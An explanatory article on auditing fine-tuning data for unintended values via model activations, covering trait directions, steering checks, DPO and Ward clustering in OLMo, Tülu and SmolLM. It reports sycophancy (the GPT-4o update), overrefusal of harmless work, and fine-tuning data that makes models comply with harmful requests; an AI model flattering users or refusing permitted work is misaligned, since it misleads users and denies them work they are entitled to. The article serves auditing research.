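# Auditing fine-tuning data for unintended values through a model's internals

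## How can a fine-tuning dataset teach values that nobody chose?

Fine-tuning is the part of training that turns a language model from a program that continues text into an assistant. Developers train the model on hundreds of thousands of example answers, sometimes millions, and from these it learns when to refuse, how warmly to write and how readily to back down when a user objects. Nobody reads all the examples, and some teach behavior that their makers never intended. As a result, a model can come out of fine-tuning flattering its users, refusing harmless requests or favoring one side in politics.

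A value-laden subset is a group of training examples that pushes a model towards a particular value, whether or not anyone intended it. An auditor can look for these subsets by reading the examples. A newer approach is to run the examples through the model and compare the numbers it computes internally. Most of the evidence for this approach is from 2025 and 2026.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13. It said this was incorrect and gave 13 as the correct answer. They attribute such behavior to the way developers assemble fine-tuning data from many separate datasets, each with its own purpose, which bring in accidental patterns along with the intended ones. In the public data behind Tülu 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, and 85% of those uses are in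 a single coding dataset. The finished model sometimes writes code when a prompt merely uses elaborate vocabulary.

### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a later family of models from Ai2, was trained in the usual sequence of stages (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web pages, scientific papers and code, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training adds 100 billion tokens that the developers selected for mathematics, code and general knowledge, and this data already includes some instructions and worked reasoning. A short stage of training on long documents follows.

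All training after pretraining is called post-training, or fine-tuning in the broad sense. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate given responses to given prompts. Preference training then teaches it to favour one response over another. Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics, a program can score answers by checking the result. Developers save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at the end of each stage, so an outsider who has the checkpoints can see at which stage a trait appeared.

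### Two examples that teach more than they should

Suppose a user in an SFT dataset writes that she is leaving her nursing job to sell candles online, has two months of savings, and wants a one-page business plan. The response calls this a brave and inspiring decision, then gives a competent plan. Whoever added the example wanted to teach the model to write business plans, but SFT raises the probability of every token in the response, including the praise, and nothing in the example marks the plan as the part to learn. The response never mentions her savings, and SFT teaches that omission too. A single example like this has little effect, but ten thousand with the same opening may change the model's behavior considerably.

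A preference pair consists of a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. To build such pairs for *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) had four models answer each prompt and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. A pair can favour more than the quality it was judged on. For example, a user might ask whether a poem is ready to send to a magazine. One response admires the poem at length and suggests small changes to each stanza. The other takes three sentences to point out that the last stanza repeats the first and to advise waiting. If a judge who values detail picks the long response, the pair favours not only detail but also length, warmth and the verdict that the poem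 is ready.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss for one pair, which training tries to make small, is

$$
L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)
$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_c* the chosen response and *y_r* the rejected one. π_θ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before the stage began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β scales the effect of shifts away from the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the rejected one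 lowers the loss to about 0.626.

The loss depends on the two responses only through this difference. If both open with the same sentence, the terms for that sentence cancel exactly. The model can learn anything that distinguishes the responses, and the pair doesn't record which distinction the judge cared about.

The best-documented unintended value is a preference for long responses. Ettinger and colleagues report that chosen responses tend to be much longer than rejected ones, partly because LLM judges (language models that score text against a written rubric) give long ones higher scores. They also report that models trained on such pairs become wordy. For Olmo 3's chat and multi-turn data, they kept only pairs in which the two responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. Lambert and colleagues instead used a version of DPO that divides each logarithm in the loss by the length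 of the response.

Pairs in a real dataset can also reward opposite behavior. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, lists examples from the preference data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. (Goodfire is a company that studies the internals of models.) One prompt asks for a sarcastic critique of the inconsistencies in a children's television show, and the chosen response declines while the rejected one writes it. Another asks for a poem mocking a public figure's looks, and the chosen response complies. It is hard to guess from any one pair what a model will learn from several hundred thousand like it.

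### Activations and layers

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer combines information from the current and earlier tokens and adds its result to the vector. The vector at a given layer is called the activation at that layer. OLMo 2 7B, a model with about seven billion weights, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Training changes the weights, which stay fixed while the model is in use, but the activations vary with the input text.

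Xiao and Aranguri represent a whole response as one vector by averaging the activations over its tokens. A researcher can then take the difference between the vectors for two responses to the same prompt and compare it with a trait direction, which is a direction in the same space that represents a trait such as sycophancy or refusal. This method is appealing because what a model learns from an example presumably depends on how the model represents it, and the wording alone may not reveal that representation.

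### Sycophancy, overrefusal and emergent misalignment

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or candour. Researchers measure it in several ways, and Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three of them:

- SycEval starts from mathematical and medical questions. After the model answers correctly, a simulated user objects with increasing insistence, and the score is how often the model abandons its correct answer.
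- A test by Ethan Perez and colleagues opens with a user's biography and opinions, then asks the model to pick one of two positions in politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the share of picks that match the user's view.
- ELEPHANT uses requests for personal advice, among them posts from a forum where the community had already judged the writer to be in the wrong. An LLM judge checks whether the model validates the writer emotionally, avoids direct guidance, or accepts a premise it should have questioned.

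Different tests of sycophancy can give opposite results. Yang and colleagues compared the pre-trained and SFT checkpoints of SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, and found that the sycophancy rate on SycEval fell from 65.9% to 53.4% while agreement with users' opinions rose from 71.4% to 91.8%. Anyone who claims that some data "made the model sycophantic" therefore needs to name the test they used.

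Overrefusal means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Murray and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming task, apparently because the function names contained "invoice" and "voucher". XSTest, a widely used test by Paul Röttger and colleagues, counts how many safe questions with alarming wording a model refuses, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. It also includes unsafe questions, since a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

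Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on bad data about a narrow subject, such as risky financial advice, and extends well beyond that subject. Jan Betley and colleagues introduced the term in 2025, after models they had fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of unwanted sycophancy came from GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out an update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday staff had recognized the problem, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the earlier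 version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trained the update with its usual method, fine-tuning on responses written by people or by existing models and then running reinforcement learning with several reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later said that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, evaluations before launch looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI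 launched the update.

The company called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs data, so the explanation is plausible but untested, at least in public. It also concerns a reward signal, whereas an audit of fine-tuning data looks for particular examples, though the causal question is the same.

### What it means for a subset to produce a trait

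To claim that a subset produced a trait is to claim that, had the subset been absent or different, the trained model would show less of the trait. For the case of absence this can be written as

$$
\text{effect of } S = \mathbb{E}\left[T(\text{model trained on } D)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[T(\text{model trained on } D \text{ without } S)\right]
$$

where *D* is the full dataset, *S* the subset and *T* a measured rate, such as the share of correct answers that a model abandons under pressure. The 𝔼 stands for an average over repeated training runs, because chance alone makes two runs differ. A filter-and-retrain test estimates this quantity by removing the suspected examples and training again, and compares the result with removing equally many at random. Researchers can also keep the prompts and alter the rest, for instance by swapping the chosen and rejected labels.

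If removing a subset of the data doesn't change a habit, that doesn't prove the subset played no part in teaching it. When two subsets teach the same habit, removing only one may change nothing, even though removing both would end it.

The claim that a subset of the data *displays* a trait is much weaker than the claim that it teaches the trait. It can mislead in both directions, since a subset may display a trait without teaching it or teach a trait without displaying it. Tülu 3's SFT data includes CoCoNot, a set of about 11,000 prompts meant to teach the model to push back against users. Roughly 250 of them ask when someone invented something he didn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses correctly object. The trained model then wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained models with varying numbers of these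 examples and found that using fewer led to fewer denials of true facts. Adding questions with true premises also reduced them. Someone searching the data for false denials would have missed these examples, because every objection in them is correct.

Conversely, some fine-tuning data seems to have little effect on a model. *Watch the Weights* (2025), a study of how fine-tuning changes a model's weights, estimated that between 1.74% and 3.74% of an OLMo model's fine-tuning examples were political, but its method found no corresponding change. Mathematics made up 4.84% of the SFT data and 7.74% of the preference data, yet the model solved only 8.5% of the school problems in the benchmark GSM8K, compared with 80.6% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. This evidence is less conclusive because the method may have missed something and the two models also differ in pre-training. Still, it fits the paper's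 suggestion that including relevant data may not be enough to change behaviour.

A subset of the data *resembles* a trait when the model's activations on it line up with the trait direction. Yang and colleagues score whole datasets this way and warn, with good reason, that the scores are not "causally definitive". SFT barely changes the weights when the model already assigns a flattering response a probability near 1, however strongly the response resembles sycophancy. If both responses in a preference pair flatter the user equally, DPO will mostly teach the other differences between them. And a direction meant to capture sycophancy may partly capture warmth or length, in which case friendly and candid answers will also score high.

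### Why the evidence comes from OLMo, Tülu and SmolLM

Nobody outside OpenAI can run a filter-and-retrain test on GPT-4o, because the test requires the training data, the checkpoint from just before the stage being tested, and the recipe for repeating that stage. Most companies that publish a model's weights don't release its training data. By contrast, Goodfire researcher Leon Bergen told Ai2 (2026) that with Olmo 3, "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect.

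*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) announced the release of all training code, datasets, checkpoints and logs for OLMo 2. The preference data for the 7B model has about 378,000 pairs, with responses from a pool of 20 language models. Olmo 3's post-training collection is called Dolci. The part for its Instruct models, which answer without a long chain of reasoning first, has 2,152,112 SFT prompts and 259,922 preference prompts. About 110,000 of the SFT prompts come from three safety datasets, including CoCoNot. The Tülu 3 mix has 939,344 SFT prompts, plus 271,409 preference pairs for the 8B model. Yang and colleagues add SmolLM3, with three billion weights, as a third family with open data and a checkpoint for each stage. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pre-training data is not public, so auditors cannot trace a trait that was already present in Llama any further back.

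These datasets were built with care. Goodfire describes Dolci as the work of people trying hard to make the best models possible. It still found that DPO on Dolci or on Tülu 3's preference pairs made models less robust to certain harmful requests while improving their general performance. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose training data may have different unintended effects.

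Researchers can test the effect of training examples by repeating a stage with different examples removed, but some stages take too much compute to repeat many times. Olmo 3's 32B Think model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100 graphics processors, and 47 of those days went to pre-training and mid-training. The DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B took ten hours on eight H100s, so researchers can repeat it many times.

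## How can a trait and a training example be compared inside a model?

To choose which training examples to remove for a filter-and-retrain test, an auditor can rank them by how far their activations extend along a trait direction.

### From contrasting responses to a trait direction

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't, preferably to the same prompts.
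2. Run each prompt and response through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations over the tokens of each response, then over all responses in each group.
4. Subtract the average for the group without the trait from the average for the group with it. The result is the trait direction.
5. Turn each training example into a vector at the same layer and score it against the direction.

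Suppose a model had only two numbers per activation. If activations averaged (5, 9) for flattering responses and (2, 5) for candid ones, the difference would be (3, 4). This vector's length, or norm, is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing the vector by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), a direction of norm 1. Real models have thousands of numbers per activation, but the arithmetic is the same.

Researchers collect the contrasting responses in several ways. Much of the later work follows *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, in which the same model answers questions under an instruction to show the trait and again under an instruction to avoid it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) does this for 53 traits. Yang and colleagues took 450 questions from the Perez opinion test and contrasted the answer letter that agrees with the user with the one that doesn't. At Goodfire, Xiao and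 Aranguri contrasted responses from two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. DPO had made the model comply with harmful requests that come with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Out of 8,000 generated requests, they kept the 150 on which only the DPO checkpoint complied, and only when the formatting instruction was present.

Chen and colleagues also used their directions to identify fine-tuning data that would give a model a trait. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic datasets with known flaws, such as bad medical advice or faulty arithmetic, and an LLM judge scored the trained models' answers for the trait from 0 to 100. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) reused this set-up with an even mix of flawed and sound examples, and found that retraining without the highest-scoring examples weakened the trait.

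### Three ways to represent an example

The last of the five steps leaves open which vector should stand for a training example. Write *a*(*x*, *y*) for the average activation over response *y* to prompt *x*, and *v̂* for the trait direction with norm 1. Three scores are in use:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{own activation:}\quad & \hat v \cdot a(x, y)\\
\text{projection difference:}\quad & \hat v \cdot \left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right]\\
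\text{chosen minus rejected:}\quad & \hat v \cdot \left[a(x, y_c) - a(x, y_r)\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

The own-activation score needs one pass through the model per example. Kowal and colleagues scored 1,000 examples this way in 57 seconds. But the score also flags text the model would have written anyway, such as praise for the nurse's candle business when the model already praises every career change.

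Projection difference, which comes from *Persona Vectors*, corrects for this. Here *y′* is the model's response to the prompt before training, so the score measures how far the training response departs from that response. If both responses flatter the nurse equally, the score is near zero. But the model has to answer every prompt in the dataset, which raised the time for 1,000 examples to 142 seconds. Kowal and colleagues, who derive both scores as simplified influence functions, found projection difference the best of four methods for tracing sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B to opinion and medical data. They suspect it helped because the model was already somewhat sycophantic.

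Both scores rely on harmful data resembling the trait it teaches. Training on faulty solutions to school mathematics problems can make a model more malicious in general, even though the solutions themselves contain no malice. On a dataset of these solutions, the own-activation score sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples, and projection difference became less reliable than gradient-based methods.

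For preference pairs, the natural score is the chosen response's projection minus the rejected one's, since the DPO loss depends on the same contrast. This score can have the opposite sign from the projection difference. Suppose that on a flattery direction, the model's own response has a projection of 3, the chosen response 2 and the rejected response −1. The chosen response's projection difference is 2 − 3 = −1, so imitating it through SFT should make the model less flattering. But the pair scores 2 − (−1) = 3, so DPO on it should make the model more flattering. An auditor therefore has to choose a score that fits the training method.

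### Projection and cosine

Given a difference vector *d*, an auditor can measure its agreement with the trait direction in two ways. The projection, *v̂* · *d*, is the distance that *d* extends along the direction. The cosine is the projection divided by the norm of *d*. It lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the angle. With the direction (0.6, 0.8), four difference vectors give these results:

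| Difference vector | Norm | Projection | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 | 1 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5 | 1 |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | 5 | −1.8 − 3.2 = −5 | −1 |

If flattery points along (3, 4), the vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) have the same cosine similarity with it, but the first has ten times the projection. The vector (4, −3) is as long as (3, 4) but perpendicular to the trait, as when two responses differ a good deal in something other than flattery. A preference pair at (−3, −4) points away from flattery, so it rewards candour.

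*Persona Vectors*, Kowal and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all use projection. Yang and colleagues explain that cosine would favour short examples with small norms, whatever their content. In the table, (0.3, 0.4) has a cosine of 1 although the two responses barely differ. Projection can instead favour large differences that have little to do with the trait. Two responses in different languages might differ by (30, −20), almost entirely in ways unrelated to the trait. The projection is still 2, four times that of (0.3, 0.4), while the cosine is only 0.06.

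Goodfire ranks preference pairs by cosine, which ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 in OLMo 2's preference data. In 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so both extremes are strong matches, even allowing for real activations being far from random. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses cosine, to look for harmless-seeming instruction data that weakens a model's refusals. It scores each example by its cosine with the average unsafe response minus its cosine with the average refusal.

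### Steering as a check on the direction

A difference between two averages always yields some direction, whether or not the model uses it. Researchers therefore add the direction to the activations while the model is writing and see whether its behaviour changes. This is called steering. Yang and colleagues replace the activation *a* at one layer with

$$
a + \alpha\,\sigma\,\hat v
$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the contrast examples' projections on the direction, and α runs from −3 to 3. Scaling by σ makes a given α comparable between layers and models. They then put 20 prompts to each model that fish for approval, for instance of a feeble wedding toast, and had an LLM judge score the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 100. As a control they added random directions of the same size. At layer 15, the results were:

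| Model | No steering | Sycophancy direction, α = 3 | Random directions (mean of three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 23.0 | 49.5 | 27.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.5 | 48.5 | 22.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 27.2 | 34.5 | 23.7 |

The direction clearly works in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, and the answers stayed coherent. In OLMo 3, the rise is about 7 points, roughly twice its standard error, so it weakly supports using the direction to score data.

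A stricter check includes a case where behaviour should stay the same. Goodfire added its direction to the OLMo 2 checkpoint from before DPO. Compliance rose substantially for harmful requests with a formatting instruction and hardly at all for those without one. DPO had produced the same pattern, so the direction seems to capture this particular behaviour rather than harmfulness in general.

A steering vector can have the intended effect on average and still fail on many samples. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested steering on a range of datasets and found that it moved 29% to 43% of samples in the wrong direction, depending on the kind of prompt used to build the vector. On the least steerable datasets, about half of the samples moved in the wrong direction.

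### Layers, tokens and centring

Steering tends to work best near the middle of a network. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) built a direction from unsafe and safe answers to the same medical questions and added it at different layers of Qwen2.5-14B. Adding it at middle layers produced the most unsafe advice, and adding it at early or late layers produced far less. Xiao and Aranguri tried layers 16 to 26 of the 32 in OLMo 2 7B and chose layer 20.

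The choice of layer can still go wrong, as Yang and colleagues found. They picked the layer where steering most changed the model's answers to held-out questions with two lettered options. In SmolLM3, subtracting the direction lowered the probability of the sycophantic option from 0.83 to 0.57, as it should, but adding the direction also lowered it, to 0.65. Steering was shifting the balance between the letters A and B in the same way regardless of which option matched the user's view. Strong positive steering also made the models answer "Agree" even to users who wanted them to disagree.

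This rule selected layer 13 for OLMo 3. On the open-ended prompts, adding the direction at that layer raised sycophancy by only 0.8 points, while subtracting it lowered sycophancy by 11. A rule that required both adding and subtracting to work would have selected layer 26. The 20 open-ended prompts all ask for agreement, so they can't fully distinguish a sycophancy direction from one that simply makes the model say yes.

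A model also doesn't necessarily learn a trait in the layer where steering works best. Steering Qwen2.5-14B at late layers had little effect, but when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only its last three layers on unsafe medical advice, the model still learned to give such advice, with less spillover into other subjects.

To choose a layer, Li and colleagues scaled each layer's weights up and down by 10% or 20% and counted how often the model refused harmless requests. In Llama 3 8B, layer 13 had the largest effect. To test that choice, they ranked the examples in Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, by the activations at each layer from 11 to 31, and fine-tuned the model separately on each layer's 1,000 highest-ranked examples. The selection from layer 13 made the model comply with harmful requests most often on all three benchmarks. This test takes many training runs, but it shows an auditor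 whether a layer's scores pick out data that changes the model.

Averaging over tokens can also distort a score. If a 400-token business plan opens with 20 tokens of praise that each have a projection of 5, and the rest have 0, the average is 0.25, although SFT will teach the praise in full. Yang and colleagues note that answers of one or two tokens, which leave little or nothing to average, get extreme scores and account for part of the high and low tails in some datasets. Li and colleagues avoid averaging by reading only the final token, where the model has processed the whole response, but the score then depends entirely on what the model still represents at that point.

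Centring means subtracting the dataset's average activation from each example. Two examples might have activations (103, 4) and (97, −4) in a dataset whose mean is (100, 0). If the trait direction is (0.6, 0.8), their projections on it are 65 and 55 and their cosines with it are 0.63 and 0.57, so both appear to point along the trait. After centring, they become (3, 4) and (−3, −4), with projections of 5 and −5 and cosines of 1 and −1. Centring lowers every projection by the same amount, here 60, so it doesn't change a ranking by projection, but it can change a ranking by cosine. Difference vectors don't need centring, because the mean cancels when one activation is subtracted from another.

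Yang and colleagues subtract the mean of all the training data they score for a model, so that zero represents the average training example. Subtracting the same vector from everything doesn't change the gap between chat-formatted and plain text, so this step can't remove the constant offset between the two formats, although they write that it does. Their comparisons between chat datasets are therefore safer than those between chat data and web pages.

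### What the contrast set captures

A sycophancy direction can also measure warmth, because it contains every consistent difference between the two groups of responses. Suppose the first number in the two-number model tracked flattery and the second tracked warmth. The direction (0.6, 0.8) would give a warm but candid response at (0, 5) a score of 4, and a cold but flattering one at (5, 0) a score of only 3. Real activations don't have labelled coordinates, so an auditor would not see the mistake by looking at the direction alone.

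There are signs of such mixing in practice. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) warns that persona directions may be partly entangled with refusal. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) used AUROC to measure how well several directions separate responses that an LLM had labelled. AUROC is the probability that a random response with the property scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A direction for impoliteness scored 0.98 at separating contemptuous responses from the rest. A direction for sycophancy scored only 0.57 at separating responses built around pushback from those with none, even though pushing back is close to the opposite of sycophancy.

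Using the same prompt on both sides removes differences in subject matter, and balancing the answer letters, as Yang and colleagues did, removes a simple preference for A or B. They also built a second direction from other questions, and its cosine with the first was between 0.89 and 0.96. This suggests that the direction depends little on the particular questions, though both sets consist of biographies followed by an opinion question. The direction also comes from the activation at a single answer letter, whereas the training data consists of whole responses, so agreeing by letter and flattering someone over three paragraphs may not produce similar activations.

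Contrasting unsafe responses with refusals also improved Li and colleagues' ranking. When they dropped the refusals and measured only similarity to unsafe responses, training on the 1,000 examples ranked most harmful did less damage than before, and training on the 1,000 ranked safest did more. Similarity to unsafe responses presumably includes much that any response to the same requests would share, and subtracting the refusals removes it.

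An auditor can test a contrast set with little compute by checking whether its pairs' difference vectors point in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computed the cosine between each pair's difference vector and the average of all of them. Steering worked better when the mean of these cosines was higher. It was unreliable mainly because the vectors pointed in different directions, rather than because their sizes varied. For example, if half the pairs in a sycophancy set differ mostly in praise and the other half mostly in giving way under pressure, their average may represent neither well.

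Even a clean steering result doesn't show that a trait has only one direction. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) lowered the sycophancy rate of Gemma 2 27B, initially 59.7%, by 8.9 percentage points with a direction built for sycophancy and by 9.6 with a direction for the persona of a skeptic. Random directions had little effect on average. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), such persona directions are largely independent of the sycophancy direction geometrically. Two directions can therefore both pass the steering check and rank the same training data quite differently.

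### Two models without a usable direction

Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction for capitulation, in which a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B trivia questions, then challenged the answers with one of four scripted objections, such as "Are you sure?" The models switched from a correct to a wrong answer in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, respectively. For each question on which a model sometimes gave way and sometimes held firm, the researchers averaged the activations just before the second answer for each outcome, then subtracted the average for holding firm from the average for giving way.

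In a pilot with 52 cases from 13 questions, the direction separated the two outcomes in Qwen with an AUROC of 0.81 when the researchers tested it on the same cases they had used to build it. When they built it from some questions and tested it on others, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Each activation had 1,536 numbers, about 30 for every case, and with that many numbers a difference between averages can separate almost any labelling of the data used to compute it.

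The full experiment did little better, with a best AUROC on held-out questions of 0.582 in Qwen and 0.548 in Llama. The researchers repeated the whole procedure with shuffled labels to see what chance alone would produce, which set thresholds of 0.574 for Qwen and 0.581 for Llama. Qwen barely passed its threshold and Llama fell short. Both were far below 0.70, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for a usable direction. The same procedure detected whether a prompt contained any objection with an AUROC of 1.000 in both models, so the method itself was sound. The researchers had planned to intervene on the activations only if they found a usable direction, so they never ran that test.

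The result doesn't rule out scoring data for sycophancy. The two models are very small, and steering has worked in models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights. Aamir and Bin Adil also read the activations before the model responded, to predict whether it would give way. An audit uses activations from a finished response, which already contains any capitulation, so detecting it should be easier. The warning about overfitting still applies. Xiao and Aranguri averaged 150 difference vectors of 4,096 numbers each, a ratio similar to the pilot's, but their direction is supported by its effect on behaviour on a separate set of prompts.

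Accuracy on held-out text is not enough by itself either. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) took eight persona directions in Qwen3.6-27B that had each separated held-out examples perfectly, and used them to compare two kinds of training text that teach a model the same false facts. Only the sycophancy direction distinguished the two kinds for all seven facts, and according to the paper, even this result is hard to interpret as a clean sign of the misalignment that the training caused. This kind of screening will also miss anything a dataset teaches that nobody thought to build a direction for.

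## Can clustering find the responsible subsets when nobody knows what to look for?

Clustering groups items by similarity without labels, so an auditor can apply it to training data before anyone has named a trait. Someone still has to read examples from each group and work out what they have in common, but that takes far less time than reading every example. Researchers at Goodfire have published two methods of this kind for preference data. One matches preference pairs with changes in a model that has already been through DPO. The other searches the data beforehand and predicts what the model will learn. (Murray and colleagues work from descriptions of the data in words instead.)

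### Matching behaviour changes with preference pairs

Xiao and Aranguri took random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots, and had the SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B answer each one. They ran both answers through the SFT checkpoint and subtracted the SFT answer's average activation from the DPO answer's. This vector represents how DPO changed the model's behaviour on that prompt. Each preference pair also has a difference vector, which is the chosen response's activation minus the rejected response's.

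Their trait direction was an average of behaviour changes on prompts chosen to show one known problem. For clustering, they compute the cosine between every behaviour change and every preference pair, without choosing prompts to match a known problem or averaging the changes. This gives a matrix with a row for each test prompt and a column for each pair. A high cosine means the pair rewards the kind of change the model showed on that prompt.

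For example, suppose only the DPO checkpoint complies with a certain harmful request. That request's row will have a positive cosine with a pair whose chosen response complies and a negative one with a pair whose chosen response refuses. A harmless prompt may be unrelated to both pairs but match a third, only because the DPO checkpoint's answer and the chosen response are both longer than their counterparts.

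The next step is to put similar rows together and similar columns together, using Ward's method. Each item starts as a cluster of its own. The algorithm then repeatedly merges the two clusters with the lowest merge cost, which is

$$
\text{cost}(A, B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A| + |B|}\,\lVert m_A - m_B \rVert^2
$$

Here |*A*| is the number of items in cluster *A* and *m_A* is their mean. The formula gives the increase in the total squared distance between items and their cluster means.

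Take two test prompts: a harmful request that the model now answers, and a greeting that it now answers at greater length. Four preference pairs have these cosines with them:

| Pair | Harmful request | Greeting | What the pair rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | complying |
| P2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | complying |
| P3 | −0.6 | 0 | refusing |
| P4 | 0 | 0.7 | long greetings |

P1 and P2 merge first, at a cost of ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. Their mean is (0.55, 0.1), which leaves three possible merges:

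| Merge | Cost |
|---|---|
| P3 with P4 | ½ × (0.6² + 0.7²) = 0.425 |
| P1 and P2 with P4 | ⅔ × (0.55² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.442 |
| P1 and P2 with P3 | ⅔ × (1.15² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.888 |

The next merge joins P3 and P4 because they have the smallest Ward distance, although refusing harmful requests and writing long greetings have nothing in common. Ward's method keeps merging until only one cluster remains, so the result depends on where one stops. Here the jump in distance from 0.005 to 0.425 is an obvious place to stop, but thousands of real pairs may not leave such a clear gap. Late merges are also sensitive to small changes. If P4's cosine with the harmful request were 0.05 instead of 0, P4 would join P1 and P2, at a distance of about 0.407.

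### What the clusters in OLMo 2 showed

In the matrix for OLMo 2, one cluster reflected changes in formatting and another reflected wordier greetings. Two more contained harmful requests that the SFT checkpoint refused and the DPO checkpoint answered. In one of these, the preference pairs explained the change, since their chosen responses complied and their rejected responses refused. In the other, the DPO checkpoint answered the requests even though the chosen responses refused and the rejected responses complied.

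The preference data therefore rewarded conflicting responses to similar requests, and only the model's behaviour showed which had the stronger effect. Trying to repair the dataset by deleting every pair that involves a harmful request would also remove the pairs that reward refusal, and those pairs may have kept the problem from getting worse.

Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that clustering alone would have led them to the behaviour they already knew about. Only some of the harmful requests in the clusters included a formatting instruction, so the clusters showed that compliance had risen but not that such an instruction triggered it. They had originally noticed the behaviour because the prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M that triggered it shared a very specific format. Their retraining experiments did reduce the behaviour, but by removing pairs ranked highly by the trait direction, not whole clusters.

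Random sampling can also miss small subsets. If a subset makes up 0.3% of the preference data, a sample of 1,000 pairs will contain about three of its members, too few to stand out as a cluster. The test prompts have to trigger the behaviour as well, because the matrix has no row for a change that none of them brings out.

### Splitting activations into features

If only the chosen response refuses, uses bullet points and mentions religion, the difference vector combines all three. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, separate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features:

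$$
a \approx b + \sum_g f_g\, d_g
$$

Each feature *g* has a fixed direction *d_g* and a strength *f_g*, which is zero for almost all features on any token. The vector *b* is constant. Training adjusts the directions so that a few active features reproduce the activation as closely as possible. Many features fire on something a person can recognize, such as an apology or a table.

Bhalla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT data and trained an SAE on the resulting model's activations (at layer 24 according to the main text, layer 20 according to the appendix). The SAE has about 65,000 features and uses 128 at a time. It reproduces 83% of the variance in the activations on Dolci's preference data, and an audit based on its features can't detect anything in the remaining 17%. Kowal and colleagues also built SAE features into a gradient-based attribution method.

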